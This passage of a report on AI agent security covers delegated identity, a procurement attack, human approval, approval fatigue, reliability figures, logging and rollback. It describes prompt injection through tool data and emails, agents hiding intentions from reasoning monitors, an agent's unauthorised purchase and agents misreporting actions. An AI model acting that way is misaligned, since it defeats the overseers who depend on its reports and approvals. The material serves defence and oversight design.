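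One solution is to give the agent permanent permission to update servers. This is simple, but anyone who hijacks the agent can use that permission at any time. Another is for an administrator to grant long-lasting but limited permission, such as to install signed updates on certain servers between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for the next 90 days. The agent's authority then traces back to a person, as Google's controller principle requires, and the permission expires unless somebody renews it. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats durable delegated authority as a separate use case.

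A long-lasting grant becomes a problem when the administrator leaves the company. If the grant ends with the administrator's account, the servers stop receiving updates. If it continues, the agent has power that nobody is responsible for. The company could avoid both outcomes by naming a team as the controller and transferring the grant whenever an administrator leaves.

Just-in-time credentials can make either solution safer. The patching agent would normally have no permission to install anything. When an alert arrives, a separate service would check the software vendor's signature and issue a credential for the affected servers only. A hijacker could then use the agent only while a genuine update was in progress. The log would record the event and the person who gave the standing instruction.

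Díaz and colleagues want agents that serve a whole team to have distinct identities and clear rules, so that one member can't reach another's data through the agent or accidentally trigger an action that affects a colleague.

### The procurement agent, step by step

In the joint guidance's procurement scenario, described in the first section, an attacker compromises a minor tool, then alters contracts and approves payments. The agencies write that the attacker inherits the agent's privileges but do not explain how. There are two likely ways, and a control that stops one may not stop the other.

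The attacker may steal the agent's credentials. If the tool runs on the same machine as the agent, it may be able to copy the agent's token and contact the payment system directly. The attacker may instead feed the agent false data. For example, a tool that looks up delivery dates could return a message saying that a contract has changed and a payment is overdue. The agent would then request the payment itself, using its real key. The agencies call the scenario a confused deputy and mention "carefully crafted requests", a phrase that fits false data better than theft.

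| Point in the scenario | Recommended control | What it would have stopped | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation gives the agent broad access | Minimum permissions for its role | Changes to contracts | Fraudulent payments, because approvals are part of its job |
| Nobody rechecks the access | A central decision on each request | Use of permissions the organisation has since withdrawn | Anything an over-generous policy still allows |
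| Other agents come to trust it | Authentication between agents | Messages from an impostor | False statements from the real procurement agent |
| The attacker compromises a tool | Trusted registry | An unknown tool or agent put in place of the real one | The real tool, which was on the list before the attack |
| The attacker gains the agent's powers | Short-lived credentials and fresh proof of identity | Use of a stolen token later or from elsewhere | An agent acting on false data |
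| The agent approves a payment | Just-in-time credentials for each purchase | Payments that match no purchase | A changed bank account on a real purchase |
| The logs look legitimate | Recorded grant chains | Nothing directly, but investigators can see which payments nobody requested | Payments under a standing grant |

Limiting the agent to the permissions it needed would have prevented the most damage for the least effort. The agent handles approvals and messages to vendors, so it needs to read contracts but has no obvious reason to change them. Without write access, it could not have altered a contract, no matter how the attacker gained control. This control also takes effect before the organisation has to detect anything.

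Payments are harder to protect because the agent's job includes approving them. Just-in-time credentials help only if the issuing service checks something other than the agent's request, such as a purchase order signed by an employee. If the service issues a credential whenever the agent requests one, an attacker who controls the agent can get one too.

Fresh proof of identity is the most technically demanding control in the table, but it doesn't help when false data misleads the agent, because the agent signs the fraudulent request with its own key and passes every check. It protects against theft only if the tool can't reach the key, so the tool has to run separately from the agent.

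Identity controls can confine an attacker to the transactions that an agent is supposed to make, but they don't detect fraud within those transactions. Even with all seven controls in place, the attacker could use the tool to change the bank account on a genuine invoice for $20,000. The payment would go through because the agent is registered, the purchase is real and the amount is correct. The payment system could stop it with an ordinary deterministic rule that compares the account number with the one on file.

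### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is working on agent identity separately from CAISI's broader request. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. A February 2026 paper by Booth and colleagues proposed such a project for agents and asked for comments by 2 April. The proposal covered only agents inside an organisation and excluded unknown agents from elsewhere.

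*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal replies. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the NCCoE has since decided to study consumer uses as well, such as agents that shop for people. These uses are harder because a shop has no control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it apart from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at ways to issue agents credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as early-stage.

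Since then, NIST (2026) has finalised general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, released on 15 September. On 27 October it published ten design principles for agents in a blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Every agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it serves and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, and record the agent's actions in a log the agent cannot alter.

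These principles are close to the joint guidance, and they support the result of the procurement example. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy attack requires combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. It also acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

NIST has not yet published the promised practice guide. In mid-November 2026, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI.) Companies building agents in the meantime have NIST's principles and the older standards, but no tested NIST example to copy.

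Withdrawing an agent's access quickly is one of the less developed areas. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, who pointed out that disconnecting one computer may not stop a compromised agent that can reach many services. The workshop report lists revoking credentials and containing agents based on their permissions among the areas that need more attention.

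### The objection that identity standards do not fit agents

The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, planned to extend its list of identity risks to cover agents but concluded that agents needed a separate list. According to Biometric Update, John Fiske, who chaired the work, gave several reasons. There is no standard process for issuing credentials to a new agent. An agent has no fixed location, may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and can multiply through copying. Its identity may remain after the company has shut it down. Fiske also described "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities but keeps the level of trust it received for the old ones.

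Readers of NIST's August post raised similar doubts. One wrote that an authorised agent may later switch tools or hand work to another agent, so that each permission is valid but the agent no longer does what the user intended. Another argued that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Several of the critics sell alternative products, so they have a reason to find the existing standards inadequate.

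Some of these problems have reasonably good solutions within one company. A registry with regular checks can find abandoned identities, and credentials that expire when the job ends leave less access behind. To deal with identity drift, the company could suspend an agent's registration whenever somebody adds a tool and restore it after a review. It can manage copies of an agent if each copy has to obtain its own key.

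The objection is stronger when agents work across organisations. A supplier that receives a request from a customer's agent has to trust the customer's identity service, administrators and key protection. If that agent passes the work to a third company, the supplier has to trust that company's arrangements too. NIST's first proposal avoided this problem by excluding outside agents.

The complaint about what agents do within their permissions is correct, but it applies to any identity standard, including a new one. Any scheme that checks only who is acting and with what authority would have allowed the $20,000 payment. Policy rules and human approval have to prevent harmful actions that an agent's permissions allow.

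Biometric Update reports that NIST's respondents are also divided, with some wanting new standards and a larger group preferring to develop the existing ones. The existing standards are the practical choice for a company deploying agents now, because an agent with its own identity, even an imperfect one, is much easier to trace than one using an employee's password.

### How widely organisations use these controls

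There is little reliable evidence on how many organisations follow this advice. NIST reports that credential sharing is common and that many suppliers are building registries and delegation systems, but gives no numbers for either.

Microsoft's scheme became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026), a third-party guide. Two months earlier, *The Identity Problem* (2026), an independent site by security practitioners, claimed that most agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio were of an older type without Entra's protection. This claim is unofficial and predates the general release, so it is weak evidence of the current situation. But it suggests that older agents may keep running without the new identities after a supplier introduces them.

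A company can at least count its own agents and record whether each has its own identity, when its credentials expire and who controls it. This may reveal gaps even at companies with good security. NIST notes that just-in-time access is still far from universal in organisations' existing systems, even before they add agents.

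## Human approval and how much autonomy to allow

Identity checks keep an agent within its permissions, but those permissions allowed the fraudulent $20,000 payment in the last section. An organisation therefore has to decide which permitted actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. The bodies disagree most clearly on this question. The six agencies' joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. AWS wants agents to earn more autonomy through good performance, up to full autonomy for some kinds of operation.

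### The low-risk rule and the case against it

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners state the rule in their introduction but do not define "low-risk". They add in their conclusion that organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Until then, they say, organisations should put containing risk and being able to reverse an agent's actions ahead of efficiency.

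Their best argument is that nobody can yet test agents well enough. They write that small changes in wording can alter the result of a security evaluation, that evaluations cover only some real working conditions, and that these gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A company that can't measure how often its agent fails can't weigh the benefits against the risks, but it can limit the damage a failure can do.

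The rule also suits the agencies' readers, who include operators of critical infrastructure. A water company that waits a year before using agents loses some efficiency, which is less serious than an agent shutting down a treatment plant and cutting off water to people who had no say in the decision. The agencies also ask whether an organisation needs an agent at all, since it could sometimes drop a low-value process instead of automating it.

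AWS says that even a conservative analysis would find that the benefits of agents "clearly outweigh" the risks in many domains. It cites their rapid adoption by businesses and governments as evidence. That adoption shows that these organizations expect benefits, but not that anyone has measured the harm.

A better argument for AWS's position is that doing without an agent is also risky. Without the patching agent from the section on definitions, the servers stay vulnerable until the administrators wake up. A company that gives agents only trivial work also never learns how they would handle anything harder. With AWS's approach, the company can learn this while a person still makes the decisions.

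The two positions are closer than the word "only" suggests. The joint guidance also recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation gives an agent more independence step by step and takes it back after failures. It includes controls for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never attempted them. These controls may be a precaution, since the agencies want to prevent an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. Or the restriction to low-risk tasks may be only a starting point, as the conclusion implies by advising "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks".

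One of the six agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), has since leaned towards the second reading. On 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, it advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It also expects agents to become a "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. The softer wording came after a serious incident, so it probably doesn't reflect a lack of concern. But it commits only the Australian agency, which still refers readers to the joint guidance containing the stricter sentence.

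### The four levels of the AWS scoping matrix

Like IMDA, AWS separates what an agent may do, which it calls agency, from the agent's autonomy. Its scoping matrix combines the two into four levels, called scopes, and AWS illustrates each with an agent that arranges meetings.

| Scope | What the agent may do | AWS's example | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read data and follow fixed steps | Finds times when two colleagues are free | Books the meeting |
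| 2. Prescribed agency | Make changes after approval | Recommends a time and offers to send the invitation | Approves the invitation |
| 3. Supervised agency | Complete a task that a person has started | Picks the best time and books it | Asks for the meeting |
| 4. Full agency | Start tasks by itself | Reads in a summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a time | Sets the limits and checks the results |

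AWS limits Scope 1 agents to read-only access to known systems that the task needs, so an email summariser that opens any link it receives would not qualify, even if it is read-only.

The step from Scope 2 to Scope 3 matters most for approval because the agent no longer needs a person's permission to act. In AWS's example, a mistaken invitation is easy to cancel, so little is lost. If the agent paid invoices, the same step would remove the last check before money left the company.

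AWS points out that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, such as one that can do many things but needs approval for each. The matrix has no separate scope for such an agent because agency and autonomy rise together from one scope to the next. The need for approval places the agent in Scope 2, where AWS lists authentication for users and services. Authentication for the agent itself first appears in Scope 3. A company using the matrix as a checklist could therefore connect an agent to its finance system without giving the agent its own identity. Choosing controls for agency and autonomy separately would be safer.

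AWS advises organisations to start in Scope 1 or 2, move up as their experience and security improve, and be selective about Scope 4. It also warns that more autonomy does not mean less human work, because people spend less time approving actions and more time auditing them, testing the agent and maintaining complex controls. On the summary page for the framework, the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS likewise expects more human review through regular audits in the higher scopes. A small company that adopts Scope 4 to save staff time may need fewer clerks but more security engineers.

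### Which actions need a person

Díaz and colleagues at Google require explicit confirmation for critical or irreversible actions. AWS requires a human decision for "high-consequence" operations, and the joint guidance requires one for actions with a high impact or serious consequences if they go wrong.

| Action | Google | Joint guidance | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or changing data | Deleting large amounts | Deleting critical records | Changing high-value production data |
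| Making payments | Significant transactions | No example | Financial transactions of any size |
| Sending information out | Outside email after reading a suspicious source | Any traffic leaving the network | Sensitive information |
| Changing how systems run | Security settings | System resets | No example |
| Deleting logs | No example | Held until a person approves | No example |

A missing example doesn't mean that an action is exempt. Changing security settings would presumably count as high-impact under all three rules.

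The agencies' rule on outgoing traffic is the strictest. Read literally, it requires approval for every email an agent sends outside the network and every external web page it opens, which would make many agents useless. AWS's rule covers only sensitive information, but something has to recognise which information is sensitive. For the invoice agent, a practical compromise would be to let it send replies without attachments to known suppliers and require approval for anything else.

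The joint guidance recommends that organisations classify each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choose safeguards to match. If the invoice agent could also change a supplier's bank details, the company could easily restore the old account number, but it might never recover a payment sent to the new account in the meantime. An assessment therefore has to consider an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

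The agencies provide no scale for impact, likelihood or reversibility. A company that multiplied impact by likelihood could give the same score to a frequent small error and a rare disaster, then treat them alike. The company can prevent this by requiring human approval for every irreversible action above a certain impact, however unlikely an error seems.

The agencies also say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. If the model decided, a hidden instruction could cause it to treat a large transfer as routine. The approval step can also fail without an attacker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation. A policy engine can prevent this by holding the purchase until the user confirms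 it.

The approval also needs protection. For Scope 2, AWS recommends that approvers use multi-factor authentication, that the system cryptographically sign each decision, and that approvals expire. If approvals didn't expire, an attacker might reuse Monday's approval to make a second payment on Friday.

Approvers can decide well only if they see what the agent is about to do. In the red-teaming contest described earlier, successful attacks left no trace in the agent's final answer, and a manipulated agent could also misdescribe a pending action. The approval screen should therefore take the recipient, amount and attachments directly from the tool call, not from the agent's summary. The read-only and sensitive-data labels that Díaz and colleagues propose would also help reviewers.

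For actions with moderate stakes, the joint guidance suggests approval by several agents instead of a person. High-stakes actions need approval from both the agents and a person. Using agents for moderate-stakes approvals saves people's time, but agents built on the same model may miss the same problems. When a person also reviews an action, they may look less carefully if they see that several agents have already approved it.

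None of these texts explains how to tell whether human review is working. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2026) asked NIST to define who should review coding agents' work, at which points, and how to measure whether that oversight is adequate in high-risk settings.

### Approval fatigue

AWS warns against requiring human approval for everything, because reviewers with too many decisions start to approve by reflex. The organisation can then blame these reviewers, whom AWS describes as "placed in a position to fail", for errors they had little chance of catching.

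Some illustrative arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, of which 8 could do serious harm.

| Policy | Actions reviewed | Time for each | Total time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 400 | 30 seconds | 200 minutes |
| Approve only consequential actions | 8 | 3 minutes | 24 minutes |

Under the second policy, the reviewer spends about an eighth as much time overall and six times as long on each consequential action. Few people would spend the 200 minutes a day that the first policy requires. They would more likely speed up, and at 3 seconds an action they could approve all 400 in 20 minutes without reading most of them.

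Under the second policy, if the rules class a dangerous action as routine, no one sees it before it happens. Reviewing everything would catch that action only if a tired reviewer noticed it among 400 others, and there is now some data on how often reviewers do.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites 93% from earlier Anthropic data.

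Most permission requests are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But by Anthropic's count, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written standing rules that allow certain commands without a request, and many of those rules permit practically anything, for instance by allowing any Python program.

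Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They used the agent in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they approved.)

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits AWS's account of fatigue. But about 83% of testers missed the command even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the result, and shorter sessions would not solve the problem. Those testers may not have read the requests, may not have understood the commands, or may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs.

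Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, its classifier that blocks risky actions without asking. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have stopped only 6 more commands, and 110 would still have passed both checks. The figures 137 and 110 are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

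Anthropic sells the product and chose the commands, so other researchers need to repeat the test. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent evidence. In his example, the instructions for a malicious software package tell the agent to fetch some files before running a test. The command looks ordinary but runs a program that steals data, and he doubts that auto mode could catch it. A person reading the same command probably wouldn't catch it either.

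Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

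These results are evidence against asking a person to approve every command, which only AWS recommends, and only for its Scope 2. They provide much less evidence about a person who spends three minutes on each of eight important decisions, because nobody tested that. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Many rejections may be about taste, such as preferring a different design, rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent keeps to it. CaMeL's design would enforce this, as would the explicit control flows in the joint guidance.

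People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. They seem to replace approval in advance with watching and stepping in. This works when a long coding task is going wrong, but not when a payment has already gone through. Users who reach 750 sessions were satisfied enough to continue, so their trust may partly reflect who stayed.

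### How an agent earns autonomy

For each decision, AWS wants organisations to record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. Here are four example entries for an agent that handles supplier payments.

| The agent recommended | The person decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a $2,000 invoice | Approved | The payment was correct |
| Paying a $450 invoice | Approved | An audit found that it was a duplicate |
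| Paying a $900 invoice | Rejected | The supplier showed that it was genuine |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Rejected | Nobody checked |

The agent and the person agreed on the duplicate, and both were wrong. They disagreed on the $900 invoice, and the agent was right. Without the third column, the record would count the duplicate as a success and the $900 invoice as a failure. The company can't learn anything from the last entry until somebody calls the supplier, so it has to follow up on rejected actions as well as approved ones.

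When the record shows "sustained alignment", AWS would let the organisation replace prior approval with review afterwards, and later with full autonomy, for one type of operation or one workflow at a time. For example, the agent might pay known suppliers on its own while a person still approves every change of bank details.

Approval fatigue can make this record unreliable. If reviewers approve 97% of requests by reflex, the agent's recommendations will match their decisions 97% of the time, however good or bad the agent is. The company would then remove the reviewers because of approvals that weren't evidence that the agent was reliable. To prevent this, it could plant a few requests that reviewers should refuse, as Anthropic did, and count only the decisions of reviewers who catch them. It could also have a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's recommendation.

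AWS and the six agencies want organisations to withdraw autonomy when the evidence about an agent worsens. The joint guidance recommends protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. Under AWS's scoping matrix, organisations would require more approvals, reduce the actions available or switch the agent off while people investigate. Neither text specifies how long a good record has to be, or how many failures should lead organisations to withdraw autonomy.

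### Why a good record can mislead

Statistics give a minimum length for the record. Suppose an agent completes *n* operations without a failure. Its true failure rate *p* could still be well above zero, because a run of successes may be luck. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 payments without an error, the company can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it makes 300 payments a month, up to three a month could still go wrong.

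The formula assumes that future operations will resemble past ones, but an attacker can make sure they don't. An agent that has correctly handled 3,000 genuine invoices, none containing an attack, may still obey the first one with a hidden instruction. CAISI's hijacking tests showed that a model can do much worse once testers design attacks for it. A fraudster could also send honest invoices for six months, then attack once the company had stopped checking.

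A company can partly correct for this by testing the agent with simulated attacks and considering the results when it decides how much autonomy to allow. It should also ask what would happen if the agent failed completely. AWS seems to accept this reasoning. It would keep some limits fixed however well an agent performs, because certain actions have unacceptable consequences.

### What critical infrastructure would require

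According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. The table shows what these figures would mean, if they apply to single actions, for the illustrative agent that takes 400 actions a day. The last column uses the formula above.

| Reliability | Failures at 400 actions a day | Actions without failure needed to show it |
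|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 a day | About 300 |
| 99.9% | One every 2.5 days | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | One every 25 days | About 30,000 |
| 99.999% | One every 250 days | About 300,000 |

At 400 actions a day, an agent takes just over two years to build a record of 300,000 actions. If only the 8 consequential actions each day count, it takes about a hundred years. An operator can't establish this level of reliability through observation alone, and would also need large-scale simulation or limits that make a failure harmless.

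The Princeton group's tests suggest that agents fall well short. *RFC AI Agent Security*, the group's reply to CAISI, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reports that agents behave inconsistently from run to run, fail after small changes in their input and can't tell when they are likely to fail. In the later paper on 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues find that two years of gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may do better, but the finding is a reason not to infer reliability from a high benchmark score.

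The paper measures consistency by running each task several times. If the agent succeeds on a share *p* of the attempts at a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can score very differently:

| | Result on each task | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Succeeds on 8 of 10 attempts at every task | 80% | 0.36 |
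| Agent B | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, always fails on the rest | 80% | 1.00 |

Agent B is the better candidate for AWS's approach. A company can find out which tasks Agent B fails, keep a person in charge of those and let the agent do the others alone. Agent A may fail at any task, so no type of task is ready for it to do alone. AWS's three-part record would show this difference only if the company kept separate results for each type of task.

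The paper also tests whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. This matters because, under the joint guidance, agents should stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and AWS recommends that Scope 4 systems halt when confidence drops. Rabanser and colleagues name this match and consistency as the two areas most in need of research. An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for help, so a company shouldn't rely on the agent's stated confidence to trigger a review. Fixed rules that trigger a review based on the type of action avoid this weakness.

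Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. They score safety separately, as 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. Agents that pose different risks can still get the same safety score. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with low severity (0.25) scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks with the highest severity (1.0). The first might misfile some documents, while the second might delete a database. A company should look at the worst violations individually before it gives either agent more autonomy.

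These tests did not include attacks, so their results describe agents in normal use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) also lists reliability in high-stakes domains among the areas that still need research and guidance.

For critical infrastructure, the agencies' low-risk rule therefore has better support than AWS's general claim about benefits. The rule is harder to defend for an office agent whose mistakes are minor and reversible, because the company can safely learn from them. Even a water company could let an agent read maintenance records and draft a repair schedule for an engineer to approve, as long as the agent has no connection to the pumps.

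## Logging, monitoring and reversing an agent's actions

An organisation that lets an agent act without prior approval has to find the agent's mistakes afterwards and, where it can, undo them. It needs a record of what the agent did and why, which Google, AWS and the joint guidance from six agencies all call for. They differ on how much of the agent's internal working to record, and none specifies how long to keep the record.

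### What a record of one action contains

Suppose the invoice agent answers the supplier and attaches the full customer list. A log that records only outputs would show the message and perhaps the attachment, but not whether the manager asked for the list, the supplier's email contained a hidden instruction, or the agent picked the wrong file. The company would have to deal with an employee in the first case, an attacker in the second and a faulty product in the third.

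| Part of the record | Example | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Input and its sources | The manager's request; the supplier's email, including white text | Who, if anyone, asked for the list |
| Tool and version | Email tool, version 2.3 | Whether the tool changed after the company approved it |
| Parameters | Recipient, text, attachment | What exactly the agent tried to do |
| Identity | Invoice agent, acting for the manager | Whose permissions allowed it |
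| Approval | Rule 14 allowed it; nobody reviewed it | Which control let it through |
| Output | "Message sent", and the agent's report to the manager | Whether it worked, and what the manager heard about it |
| Label | Changes something; sensitive data | How urgent the case is |

Díaz and colleagues recommend logging inputs, tools, parameters and outputs, plus the labels in the last row of the table. Identity has its own row because when an agent uses an employee's login, its actions look like the employee's, a problem the OpenID Foundation (2026) also warns about.

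An accurate label can still leave out important information about an action. Anthropic describes an agent with no access to email that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Labeling that edit "state-changing" is accurate but doesn't indicate that another person will read the text. A label for actions that communicate with someone would be more useful here.

When several agents share a task, each may keep its own log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a wrong payment that results from decisions by separate planning, retrieval and execution agents, whose fragmented logs make it unclear which one made the error. They recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents. If every entry for a task had the same task number, an investigator could follow one payment through all three agents.

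### How the texts differ on monitoring

| | Díaz and colleagues (Google) | AWS | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Inputs, tools, parameters, outputs | Enough context for live monitoring and investigation | Prompts, tool calls, memory, decisions, actions, changes of privilege |
| Internal working | Planning, where feasible | Traces of internal state changes, in its own product | All internal processes, including reasoning |
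| Protection of the log | Protect the sensitive data in it | Agents cannot alter it | Isolated agents have no write access |
| Independent monitors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Several, which check one another |

AWS justifies its rule by arguing that no organisation would let employees edit their own audit logs. The six agencies' version would also have stopped the software-update agent from deleting the firewall logs on the malicious insider's behalf, if it covered other systems' logs as well as the agent's own.

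Anthropic recommends logging from the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and passes on its tool calls, because every action goes through it. But an agent that can run code on the same machine, under the same account, may be able to edit the harness's files. The harness could protect the log by sending each entry directly to a separate system that accepts new entries and refuses changes to old ones.

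A protected log can still contain false statements. If the agent reports "I sent the supplier a short answer" without mentioning the attachment, the log keeps that report unchanged. The agencies therefore want several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. The mail server's own log would show the attachment whatever the agent wrote. Two monitors that both read the harness's log would add much less, because both would miss whatever that log leaves out.

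The log also becomes a target for attackers, because a full record of the invoice agent's inputs contains the manager's correspondence, which is much of what the access controls were protecting. AWS encrypts the logs of prompts and responses in its Bedrock service, but Bedrock keeps these logs only for customers who turn them on. A customer who hasn't done so may discover during an investigation that the logs don't exist.

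### Limits that the agencies admit

The six agencies acknowledge that their advice is hard to follow. They write that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make logs very big, and that much of the content is repetitive or useless for oversight.

The repetition comes from how agents work. At each step, the harness usually sends the model everything so far plus whatever is new. Suppose a task has *n* steps and each adds *w* words. A log that saves the model's full input every time holds

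*w*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *wn*(*n* + 1)/2 words.

If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 words to its input, saving the full input at every step takes 2.55 million words, while saving only the additions takes 100,000. Saving only the additions would be one way to follow the agencies' recommendation of storage-efficient logging. But if the harness shortens or summarises earlier text, the log has to record that too, or an investigator will reconstruct an input the model never received.

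Tools pose a different problem because they may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary. If an agent calls a supplier's scheduling service, the company can log the request and the reply, but not where the service sent the data in between. The agencies warn that a compromised agent could use a tool to take data out unnoticed, and that a faulty tool could leak data by accident. They recommend logging tool use and results in a form people can read, but these logs cover only the company's side of the exchange. The company would need the supplier's logs for the rest, and access is easier to negotiate before signing the contract than after a leak.

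Agents can also act faster than people can watch. An agent that takes one action every two seconds would complete 450 actions in the 15 minutes an employee might take to respond to an alert. A limit of 10 actions a minute would reduce this to 150. The agencies recommend rate limits, and monitoring that can pause an agent as well as raise an alarm.

*Agentic security*, a post by AWS vice president Gee Rittenhouse, proposes a tiered response in which software contains some behaviour immediately and people decide how to handle the rest. Rittenhouse also argues that fixed detection rules written for human activity can't keep up with agents, and recommends "living baselines" that adapt as an agent's behaviour changes. These baselines are compatible with AWS's preference for deterministic controls, because the controls limit what an agent can do, while a baseline only helps people notice unusual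 behaviour.

If an attacker makes an agent send out slightly more data each week, an adaptive baseline may come to treat the larger amount as normal. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved specification, which changes only when somebody changes it. The two methods would work well together. AWS sells the monitoring service that the post recommends and gives no detection rates to support the claim that it works better than fixed rules.

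### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Díaz and colleagues want this reasoning logged, and the agencies want organisations to monitor it. If the agent had written "the email asks me to attach all customers", the log could immediately explain why it attached the customer list.

Research only partly supports relying on an agent's written reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in the same year that a monitor caught more misbehaviour when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, but that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Written reasoning is therefore worth keeping as a source of leads, but innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove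 that an agent behaved properly.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell developers to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's workings, "to ensure observability of and reasoning behind agent decisions". "Ensure" is too strong, especially as the agencies warn elsewhere that agents may misrepresent their actions. They also suggest that monitoring should flag any difference between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, which is sounder advice. If the agent's reasoning mentions only a short answer but its tool call includes an attachment, the mismatch is a warning even if the reasoning was false.

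Anthropic reports a similar limit from its tests of whether monitors can catch models that take harmful actions. It describes the coverage as "meaningful but incomplete" and concludes that safety should not depend on any single mechanism.

### Undoing an action

"Rollback" can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or undoing its effects. The agencies recommend versioning so that an organisation can return a system to "known-good agent behaviours". This means restoring an earlier model, prompt or set of tools after an update goes wrong. It stops further damage but does not restore records the agent has already changed.

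Restoring the agent also requires restoring its memory. If the invoice agent has stored a false bank account for the supplier, going back to an older prompt will not remove it. The company has to restore a copy of the memory saved before the malicious email arrived, and will lose whatever the agent has correctly learned since.

Reversing the effects depends on the action.

| Action | What the company can restore | What it cannot |
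|---|---|---|
| Changing a price in a database | The old price, if somebody recorded it | Quotes already sent with the wrong price |
| Deleting emails | The emails, while a backup exists | Deadlines missed in the meantime |
| Installing a software update | The earlier version, usually | Time lost while the servers were down |
| Editing a calendar invitation | The old description | A notice that the guests have already read |
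| Paying an invoice | The money, if the recipient or bank cooperates | The money, if they do not |
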